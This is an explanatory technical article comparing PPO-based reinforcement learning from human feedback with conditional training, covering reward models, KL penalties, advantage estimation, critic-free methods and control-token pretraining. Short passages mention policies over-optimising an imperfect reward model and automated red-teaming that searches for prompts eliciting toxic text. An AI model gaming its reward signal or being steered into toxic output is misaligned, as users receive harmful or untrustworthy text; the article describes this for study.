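# PPO-based reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with conditional training for aligning language models

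## The two approaches and the terms needed to compare them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and conditional training are two ways of adjusting a language model to produce text people prefer, such as text that is more helpful or less abusive. Both require a way to score text. In RLHF, the model generates text during training, a scoring function rates it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the model to make high-scoring text more probable. In conditional training, developers put a label for the score in front of each training text and train the model to predict the labelled text in the ordinary way. After training, they put the high-score label in front of every prompt.

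A language model could continue the prompt "My new neighbour knocked on the door and said" with "you people are trash and nobody wants you here" or with "hello, I brought you some bread". On a scale where 1 is harmless, a toxicity classifier might give the insult 0.1 and the greeting 0.9.

Under PPO, the model generates both continuations itself. The algorithm compares each one's score with an estimate of the model's average score on this prompt, which is about 0.5 if the model produces both kinds of continuation equally often. It then raises the probability of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the greeting and lowers that of the tokens in the insult. After enough rounds, the model rarely produces the insult.

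In conditional training, the developer instead writes "score: high" before the greeting and "score: low" before the insult, and training raises the probability of each response after its own label. The model can still produce the insult, but users see greetings because the software adds the high label to whatever they type.

Two papers from September 2019 show early forms of both approaches. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used PPO to tune OpenAI's GPT-2 to write continuations and summaries that human labelers preferred. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a model on text that began with a control code. Most codes named a source or a topic, but product reviews could also include their rating, which is close to a reward label.

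### The language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Reinforcement learning has a name for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given state: a policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, spell out the match. The prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and the policy's probability for a whole response y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens:

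π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The policy is the language model under training. The reference model is a frozen copy of it from before alignment training began.

Developers first train a language model by next-token maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to assign as much probability as possible to each token that came next in the training text. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the text. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the text has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on chosen examples, typically prompts paired with good responses. Conditional training also uses this loss, and the only change in Keskar and colleagues is that every probability also depends on the control code c, so π(y | x) becomes π(y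 | x, c).

### Scores and the reward model

Anything that assigns a number to a prompt and its response can serve as the reward function. For toxicity, an existing classifier is enough. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Helpfulness has no such ready-made classifier, so developers train a reward model on human judgements. They usually ask labelers to compare responses, because people are poor at giving absolute scores. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues noticed that labelers could not score responses consistently on a fine scale.

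Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the canonical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning, and traces it to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI published in 2022. For that model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine ranked responses give 36 pairs, and each pair becomes a training example for the reward model r with the loss

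loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Behind this loss stands the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use: the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Suppose the reward model gives the greeting 1.5 and the insult −0.5. The difference is 2, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the greeting is σ(2), about 88%, and the loss is a small 0.13. With the two rewards swapped, the loss would be 2.13.

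The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so the raw scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. For PPO, this shift is mostly a convenience, but conditional training can put the score itself in the prompt, and a label such as "5.0" means little until the scale is fixed.

The scores are also noisy. In the same project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labelers with 69.6%. Reward scores are therefore often wrong about human preference, and optimising hard for them can produce text that the reward model scores too highly.

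### Drift, fluency and preference

This is one reason to keep the policy near the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single next token it is

KL(policy ‖ reference) = sum over tokens of policy probability × ln( policy probability / reference probability )

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "thanks" and "idiot". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical.

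RLHF subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the average reward. If "thanks" earns a reward of 0.9 and "idiot" earns 0.1, the reference model averages 0.5 and the trained policy averages 0.82, a gain of 0.32. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.037, so the trained policy still scores higher than the reference model. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.37, which is larger than the gain, so the trained policy scores lower. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only style.

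The order of the two distributions matters, so two papers that both use "a KL penalty" may be using different penalties. Swapping the distributions in the example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, and the gap widens as the policy makes "idiot" rarer, because the original quantity cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while the swapped one grows without limit. The RLHF objective puts the policy first, while Quark, the conditional method of Lu and colleagues, puts the reference model first. Quark's penalty is therefore much larger for a policy that drops a token altogether.

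KL divergence also serves as a budget for how far training moves the policy from the SFT model. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) plotted quality against this distance and found that quality rose at first, then fell as the policy over-optimised an imperfect signal. Two methods may therefore differ in quality only because they were stopped at different distances.

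Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is a rough measure of fluency. The two-token text above has a total loss of 2.3 and so a perplexity of about 3.2, roughly what it would be if the model had chosen among three equally likely tokens each time. Researchers normally compute perplexity with a separate model; Lu and colleagues scored the output of their tuned models with the larger GPT-2 XL. Lower values suggest more fluent text, but repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so they also reported the variety of word sequences.

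Win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output, and it means little unless the judge is named. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025) tested one of their models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to instructions. The model's length-controlled win rate was 83.1% with one version of GPT-4 as judge and 60.1% with GPT-4o.

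The way ties are counted can distort a win rate just as much. When human raters compared text from Quark with text from the original GPT-2, they marked Quark's as less toxic in 21% of cases and GPT-2's in 7%. The other 72% were ties. Quark's win rate is therefore 21% if ties count as losses, 57% if they are split evenly, and 75% if they are excluded.

### Which loss, and whose text

The loss used to train a language model and the source of its training text can vary separately. The choice between PPO and conditional training is often described as one between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which doesn't distinguish between these two factors.

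*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods' gradients, the directions in which each method moves the parameters. Both gradients contain the same term, the direction that makes a given text more probable. Supervised likelihood training follows that direction with equal weight for every text in the dataset. A policy gradient multiplies it by the text's reward, so the score determines how strongly training reinforces each text. Conditional training puts the score in the input instead of multiplying by it, and the model learns which texts go with which scores.

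The formulas of Jiang and colleagues also differ in where the text comes from, which is a dataset in the supervised case and the policy's own samples in the reinforcement case. The loss does not determine this source, since one can also fit a supervised loss to text the policy has just generated. The survey reserves "reinforcement learning" for methods that sample as they train, though it acknowledges that offline reinforcement learning exists. This usage makes it easy to confuse the choice of loss with the source of the text.

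Training is offline if it uses a fixed dataset and samples no new text from the policy. It is online if the policy keeps generating text during training and the reward function keeps scoring it. On-policy training is narrower because it uses only text from the current version of the policy. Off-policy training can also use text from older versions or from other writers. Zhao and colleagues point out that these two pairs of terms are related but distinct. For example, a method that samples new text every hour but still trains on last week's samples is both online and off-policy.

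PPO is online and very nearly on-policy. It can make a few updates on the same batch of samples before generating a new one, but Lanchantin and colleagues still class it as inherently on-policy. PPO is online even if its reward model is trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, because the policy trains on newly generated text. Older papers can use these terms differently. Ziegler and colleagues apply "online" and "offline" to the collection of human labels. In their offline runs, labelers judged only text from the original model, while PPO kept generating new samples to train the policy.

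The table places four methods on both axes. Conditional alignment is the method Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) present in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. It includes the reward score in the prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a supervised loss on pairs of responses that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

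| Method | Loss | Source of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy gradient, with a KL penalty | Fresh samples: online, close to on-policy |
| Quark | Supervised likelihood after a reward token, with a KL penalty | Fresh samples added to a pool of older ones: online, off-policy |
| Conditional alignment | Supervised likelihood after a written score | Fixed dataset: offline |
| DPO | Supervised classification of preferred and rejected responses | Fixed dataset in its original form: offline |

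Quark, the best-known conditional rival to PPO, is an online method, though its supervised loss makes it easy to mistake for an offline one. Lu and colleagues call it "an online, off-policy reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm". The policy generates new text throughout training, the reward function scores it, and the new text joins the pool. When Quark scores better than PPO, the result is evidence about how to use fresh samples. It does not show that offline training beats PPO, because that comparison included no offline method.

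Experiments must hold the loss fixed to isolate the effect of the text's source. Tang and colleagues ran one preference loss, a close relative of DPO, with responses from a fixed dataset and then with responses from the current policy. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online version generally did better. They left out PPO because they saw no clear way to run its loss offline, so the effect of the text's source is hard to test for that loss. Lanchantin and colleagues made a similar comparison with DPO itself. Its AlpacaEval win rate, with the GPT-4 judge that gave the higher figures, rose from 53.2% offline to 83.1% online, while GRPO, an online relative of PPO, reached 75.2%. In that experiment, the source of the text mattered much more than the choice between the two losses. Neither paper tested a conditional loss, so the size of the effect may not carry over to conditional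 training.

Hu and colleagues compare PPO with an offline conditional method, but the two methods differ in both the loss and the source of the training text. If they score equally well, a better loss could be compensating for staler text, or neither difference could matter much, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

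## How PPO trains a language model

PPO predates its use on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It alternates between collecting samples with the current policy and making several small updates on those samples. For a language model, one iteration has six steps:

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
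2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the training code subtracts a KL penalty at each token.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates at each point in the response how much reward is still to come.
4. The code compares these estimates with the rewards that followed and gives each token an advantage. The advantage is positive if the token led to more reward than the critic expected, and negative if it led to less.
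5. An update makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. A clipping rule limits how far each probability is worth moving.
6. Another update brings the critic's estimates closer to the rewards that arrived.

The policy then generates a new batch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, used batches of 512 responses and made four updates on each batch. A full run generated a million summaries from 116,722 prompts, so each prompt was used eight or nine times.

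### A reward for every token

PPO for language models aims to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

over prompts x from a dataset and responses y sampled from the policy π. Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the cost of drifting away from it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence. The ideal policy under this objective is the reference model reweighted towards high-scoring responses.

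The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens and the code can apply the KL penalty to each token separately. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting rewards. Every token receives its KL term, and only the final token also receives the reward model's score.

Suppose the policy answers the prompt about the new neighbour with "hello friend" and an end-of-text token, the toxicity classifier scores this response 0.9, and β is 0.1. The policy gave "hello" a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.4, so the penalty is 0.1 × ln 1.25, or 0.022. For "friend", the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1, so the penalty is 0.110. Both models gave the end token 0.8, so its penalty is zero. The rewards for the three tokens are therefore −0.022, −0.110 and 0.9, which add up to 0.768.

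A response that reaches the length limit has no end token, and the reward model's score for it means little. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gives such responses a fixed score of −1, which also teaches the policy to end its responses before the limit. The KL penalty can also discourage long responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that each extra token adds to the expected penalty, which could keep a model from learning to write out long chains of reasoning.

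Published values of β vary a lot. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used 0.001, Hu and colleagues used 0.01 for their PPO baseline, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because reward models score on different scales. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

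The InstructGPT models, the best-known product of PPO, were trained partly with a supervised loss. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made the model worse at some public language benchmarks, so they added the ordinary next-token likelihood on pretraining text to the PPO objective.

### The critic and the advantages

Most of the reward arrives at the last token, but the update needs a number for every token. The critic's output V(s_t) estimates the total reward from position t to the end, where s_t is the prompt plus the tokens before position t.

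The simplest advantage estimate looks one token ahead:

δ_t = r_t + γ × V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the token's own reward, and γ discounts later rewards. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which removes the discount. If the critic's estimate rises after a token by more than the token's KL penalty, δ_t is positive. As an estimate, δ_t varies little from sample to sample, but it is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. The alternative is to add up the rewards that actually followed and subtract V(s_t). Errors in the critic do not bias the resulting gradient, but the gradient is noisy because it depends on every token the policy sampled afterwards.

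Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots, blends the two. With γ at 1, the formula is

A_t = δ_t + λ × δ_{t+1} + λ² × δ_{t+2} + …

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-token estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the sum of actual rewards minus V(s_t). The table applies this to "hello friend", with invented critic estimates.

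| Token | Reward | Critic's estimate before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello | −0.022 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 0.259 | 0.268 |
| friend | −0.110 | 0.7 | −0.010 | 0.085 | 0.090 |
| end of text | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With λ at 0, "friend" has a slightly negative advantage, because the penalty of 0.110 was larger than the 0.1 rise in the critic's estimate. With λ at 0.95, the token's advantage also includes most of the 0.1 by which the final score exceeded the critic's last estimate. Training would therefore make "friend" less probable in the first case and more probable in the second.

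Both *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.95. Ahmadian and colleagues tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on dialogue data and found that reward was highest at 1 and fell as λ fell. They suggest that noise matters less here than in robotics because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. The critic therefore has less randomness to remove, but it still introduces bias.

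The critic learns by minimising the average of

( V(s_t) − R_t )²

where R_t is the total reward from position t onwards, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) sets out. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model. *GRPO-λ* (2025) describes the weakness of this start. A reward model judges finished text, while a critic has to predict what the current policy will go on to earn. The policy is already competent when training begins, and the critic has to catch up with it.

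### The ratio and the clip

A plain policy gradient multiplies each token's advantage by the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. That is sound for one update. After the update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeating the step on the same samples often changed the policy ruinously. PPO corrects for the mismatch with the ratio

ρ_t = π_new(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

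where y_t is the token at position t, π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and π_new is the policy being updated. The loss is

loss = − average over tokens of min( ρ_t × A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest bound. The usual value of ε is 0.2.

The policy generated "hello" with a probability of 0.5, and the token's advantage is about 0.26. If an update raises the probability to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3, which the clip cuts to 1.2. Multiplying each ratio by the advantage gives 0.338 and 0.312, and the minimum is 0.312. The minimum is the same at any probability above 0.6, so raising the probability further no longer lowers the loss, and this token's gradient is zero.

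Now suppose the advantage is −0.26 and an update lowers the probability to 0.35. The ratio is 0.7, and the clip raises it to 0.8. Multiplying the advantage by each ratio gives −0.182 and −0.208, and the minimum is −0.208. The minimum is the same for any probability below 0.4, so lowering the token's probability further doesn't improve its term in the loss for this batch.

Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way, which can happen because updates for all tokens change the same parameters. If the advantage is −0.26 and the probability has risen to 0.65, the product is −0.338 unclipped and −0.312 clipped. The minimum is the unclipped product, which depends on the probability, so the gradient update still pushes the probability down.

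Clipping only removes the incentive to move further within one batch. The next batch starts again with every ratio at 1, so a token that gained 20% in each of ten iterations would become about six times as probable. The KL penalty limits the total drift from the reference model. The PPO paper also tested a KL penalty as a substitute for clipping, but that penalty measures the distance from the previous policy rather than from the reference model, as in RLHF.

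In the robotics experiments, PPO needed some limit on its updates, and clipping worked best. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, between 0.62 and 0.74 with a KL penalty instead, and −0.39 with neither. The evidence that language models need clipping is weaker. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and that switching it off slightly improved the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that a developer who makes only one update per batch can omit clipping, because the ratio is then always 1.

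### Four models at once

PPO in its usual form needs four models during training.

| Model | What it is for | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, or actor | Generates the responses and is the model that developers keep | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No |
| Critic, or value model | Estimates the reward still to come at each token | Yes |

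The old policy in the ratio does not need a fifth model, because the code can store the probabilities that policy gave to the sampled tokens. In the system Hu and colleagues used, the policy sends its responses to the other three models and combines their scores, probabilities and estimates into training examples.

The four models need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy. This took less computing power, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for a critic. Many systems reduce computation further by making the critic a small extra output on the policy network, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

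### One decision, one reward

Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit environment, meaning that each episode consists of one choice and one payoff. The choice here is the whole response, even though PPO computes an advantage for every token.

This fits how responses are rewarded, since both the labelers and the reward model judge whole responses. Ahmadian and colleagues add a formal reason. A robot cannot fully predict how the world will respond when it moves, but when a language model picks a token, the next state is always the old text with that token added. Because the model receives no outside input until the response is finished, choosing the tokens one by one amounts to choosing the whole response at once.

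A single score gives little information about individual tokens, a difficulty known as credit assignment. If the policy writes "hello, I brought you some bread, you idiot" and the classifier gives it 0.1, the low score is due to "idiot". An update that treats the response as one action also lowers the probability of "bread". "Bread" will also appear in pleasant responses, so this error averages out over enough samples, but it slows learning. Conditional training has a similar problem, because one label covers the whole text.

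A good critic would help, because its estimate would stay high through "bread" and drop at "idiot", giving that token a large negative advantage. The reward model can't replace the critic, because it is trained only on the score at the end of the text, and its scores at earlier tokens are close to meaningless. In one example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the first six tokens of a summary scored between −4.47 and −7.04, while the finished summary scored 0.65.

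Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether token-level advantages improve results. They applied REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method, to whole responses and compared it with a version that had a learned baseline at each token. GPT-4 judged the outputs of both against reference responses from the datasets. On summaries, the whole-response version beat the references 70.7% of the time and the token-level version 70.4%. On dialogue, the whole-response version's win rate was 1.5 points higher with one base model and 3 points higher with another. The dialogue responses averaged fewer than 50 tokens for the only base model with published lengths, so the finding may not extend to reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

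### Methods without a critic

If token-level advantages help so little, the critic is an obvious component to remove. Training still needs an estimate of how well the policy usually does on a prompt, but this can come from sampling several of the policy's responses to that prompt.

In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group. If four responses earn 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the average of the others is 0.367 for each response that earned 0.9, so its advantage is 0.533. Each response that earned 0.1 has an advantage of −0.533. RLOO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward of the whole response and does not use clipping.

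Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps more of PPO. It retains the ratio and the clip, but it calculates the advantage of response i as

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and gives that same value to every token in the response. *CRAFT* (2026), which applies GRPO to telecoms networks, notes that the KL penalty goes directly into the loss and that implementations add a small constant to the denominator. GRPO therefore drops the critic, its loss and GAE. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, developers can do without a learned reward model as well.

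Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can give small differences in reward as much weight as large ones. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.52, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.48. For the second set, RLOO would give advantages of 0.027 and −0.027. A noisy reward model can easily produce a gap of 0.04 by chance, and GRPO would weight it as heavily as a gap of 0.8. If all the rewards are equal, the reward gives no signal.

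Later variants address other weaknesses. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO's training procedure and an artificial growth in response length. *APPO* (2026) describes DAPO, a ByteDance system that makes four changes to GRPO, including a different clipping rule and a loss calculated over tokens. ByteDance designed these changes to keep training stable on long chains of reasoning and to keep the policy's output varied.

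In the tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO with four responses per prompt won 77.9% of comparisons on summaries, against 67.6% for PPO, again with GPT-4 as judge. On dialogue with a Llama model, the gap was much wider, at 64.1% to 32.0%, but PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have had poor settings. The summarisation gap is more believable, and it means that a conditional method that matches PPO has not necessarily matched the best reinforcement learning available.

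### What developers use now

Most open work on reasoning models uses methods without a critic. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), the open-source community has largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* that PPO suits such models badly because the critic takes extra memory and computation, and its estimates become unreliable over long responses. This describes published research and open-source software, but companies that train closed models may do something else.

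The term "PPO" can include GRPO. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) calls PPO and its variants the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. It describes the variants as differing in how they compute the advantage, and by that definition GRPO is one of them.

Some researchers now think the field abandoned critics too early. *Bringing Value Models Back* reports that methods with a critic learn more from the same number of samples. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, PPO generally outperformed GRPO when each update used few responses. With larger batches, GRPO matched PPO versions that relied lightly on the critic and often outperformed those that relied on it heavily. When the two methods performed equally well, GRPO needed less computation. *EVPO* (2026) found that a critic helps in some phases of training and hurts in others, and that a standard measure of how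 well the critic's estimates track the actual rewards predicts when it will help.

PPO with a critic is still common in RLHF, where the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used it with Anthropic's dialogue dataset and a public reward model, with a clip range of 0.2, λ = 1 and β = 0.001. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) develops a way to select training samples specifically for PPO. A few reasoning projects have also kept the critic, including *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, which used λ = 0.95.

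## Conditional training on a fixed dataset

Unlike PPO, conditional training on a fixed dataset finishes the scoring before training starts, and the policy generates nothing until someone uses it. The recipe has four steps:

1. A reward function scores every text in an existing dataset.
2. The developer turns each score into a control token and puts it in front of the text. It can be a special token, a number or a phrase.
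3. The policy trains on the labelled text with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. In use, the software puts the control token for high reward in front of whatever the model has to continue.

For a prompt x, a response y and a control token c, the loss is

loss = −ln π(y | x, c)

The score enters this loss only through c, so there is no advantage to estimate and no need for a critic. Good and bad responses have equal weight. The basic loss also has no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model.

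### Where the idea came from

CTRL's training text already had this format, but the idea of conditioning on reward came from reinforcement learning. In 2019, the same year as CTRL, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning. His method takes the desired reward as an input and outputs an action, whereas many reinforcement learning methods predict the reward an action will bring.

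*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) did this with the kind of network that language models use. Its model reads a desired return together with the past states and actions, and predicts the next action. It matched or beat the best offline reinforcement learning methods of its type on Atari games and simulated robots, but these comparisons did not include an online method such as PPO.

The number in front of each action is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come. If a player had 3 points at a certain move in a recorded game and finished with 10, the return-to-go at that move is 7. A scored response receives its whole reward at the end, so its return-to-go is the same at every token and one label at the front is enough.

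### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used control tokens from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate goals were prose without toxic language, prose without personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. They cut each document into segments (sentences in prose, lines in code) and put a "good" or "bad" token before each one.

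For a document with segments z₁ to z_n, the loss is

loss = −ln π(c₁, z₁, c₂, z₂, …, c_n, z_n)

where c_i is the good token if the reward of z_i is at least a threshold t, and the bad token otherwise. The control tokens are part of the document here, so the model also learns to predict them. Left alone, it could write a bad token in the middle of a text and carry on accordingly. Korbak and colleagues therefore began every sample with the good token and, for prose, set the probability of both control tokens to zero from then on. For code they blocked only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each new line, and deleted these tokens afterwards.

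For personal information and code style, the threshold was zero, so a single detected violation made a segment bad. Toxicity has no such natural threshold, because the classifier gives every sentence some probability of being toxic. The team tried several thresholds and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with closeness to GPT-3, a much larger model whose output served as a standard of general ability. The chosen threshold was a toxicity probability of about 0.00056, which was so strict that only about 5% of sentences received the good token.

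A strict threshold changes what the bad token means. Suppose 100 training sentences begin with "My new neighbour is", and 10 of them go on to an insult. A model trained without labels learns to insult the neighbour 10% of the time. If only the 30 mildest sentences pass the threshold, the model never produces an insult after the good token, but it produces one after the bad token in only 10 cases out of 70, or 14%. The good token then reliably produces harmless text, while the bad token means little more than that a sentence did not pass the threshold. The drawback is that the model has fewer examples from which to learn what follows the good token.

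Labels on segments worked substantially better than labels on whole documents. Greater precision is a likely reason, though the paper doesn't isolate the cause. If two of the 40 sentences in a forum thread are abusive, labeling the whole thread bad associates 38 harmless sentences with the bad token, and labeling it good associates the two abusive ones with the good token. Segment labels narrow credit assignment from a document to a sentence. They also suit the classifier, which had learned mainly from short comments.

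The team left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3 and reduced alignment negligibly. They suspect that text without control tokens is out of distribution for a model trained only on labelled text.

Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models halfway through pretraining and used the conditional loss for the second half only. These models produced 0.0018 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0013 for models that had control tokens throughout. Labelling from the start also worked better for toxicity. Switching late is difficult partly because the model has to learn two tokens it has never seen, and its performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the switch. They also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but left those runs out because the results could not compete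 with supervised fine-tuning, so their published comparison gives no precise results for PPO.

### A reward written into the prompt

Hu and colleagues instead apply their conditional alignment method during fine-tuning. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and trained a reward model on human comparisons. The reward model then scored about 100,000 existing responses from the supervised fine-tuning and reward model datasets. Its raw scores had no fixed range, so the team subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. A reward of 0 meant an average response, and a reward of 1 a response one standard deviation better than average.

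Each training example has the user's instruction first, then a label that opens the assistant's turn, a marker for the reward, the reward itself as a decimal number, and finally the response. With r for the written reward, the loss is

loss = − sum over tokens of ln π(y_t | x, r, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The sum covers only the response, so unlike the models of Korbak and colleagues, this one does not learn to predict its own label. It also does not have to learn an arbitrary code, because it has already learned how digits work. Using a number also shows the model how far apart two rewards are. With a cut-off of zero, responses with rewards of 0.1 and 2.4 would both be labelled "good".

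### What the model learns from bad text

Conditional training keeps bad text in the dataset and trains the model to predict it after a token that marks it as bad. The alternative, filtering, deletes this text along with anything useful in it. A rude forum post, for example, can contain correct grammar and a true fact about car engines. A conditional model uses the same parameters to generate text after the good token, so what it learns about engines from the post can be useful there too.

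The tests support this, though not uniformly. Korbak and colleagues used the same number of training tokens for filtering as for the other methods, which meant repeating the documents that were left. On personal information and on code, filtering moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method they tried. After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, however, the models for personal information differed little, averaging 72.5 with conditional training, 72.1 with standard training and 71.4 with filtering. The spread across repeated runs was about 0.5 to 0.9 points. Filtering did at least as well as conditional training at writing working programs.

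Hu and colleagues found a clearer gap. They fine-tuned one model on only the responses with above-average rewards and another on all the responses, labeled with their rewards. GPT-4 gave the filtered model an average of 6.05 out of 10 and the conditional model 7.06. The starting model scored 6.45, so fine-tuning on the filtered responses made it worse. In this case, the low-scoring responses were useful as long as they were labeled.

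Two later studies also suggest that removing bad text can backfire. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, measured how often 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on raw web text and 43.8% for one pretrained on only the safest text. They think this is because the second model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. Neither study's finding depends on control tokens, so they support keeping bad text but don't show that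 labelling it helps.

A conditionally trained model can still write the bad text. Korbak and colleagues' models tended to produce toxic text when they started from the bad token. A developer can delete that token before releasing the model so that users can't request such text directly, but the model keeps the ability to write it, and a prompt can elicit it without any control token. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would provoke violations, conditional models did much better than standard ones, but the conditional models' scores kept getting worse with no clear sign of levelling off.

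### Choosing what to ask for

When generating text, there is only one sensible choice of control token if the model was trained with two, but a model conditioned on a numerical reward accepts any value, and the training loss doesn't determine which is best. Hu and colleagues conditioned generation on a reward of 5.0, although most of their training examples had rewards between −2.5 and 2.5. They report that 5.0 was the better choice but give no results for other values.

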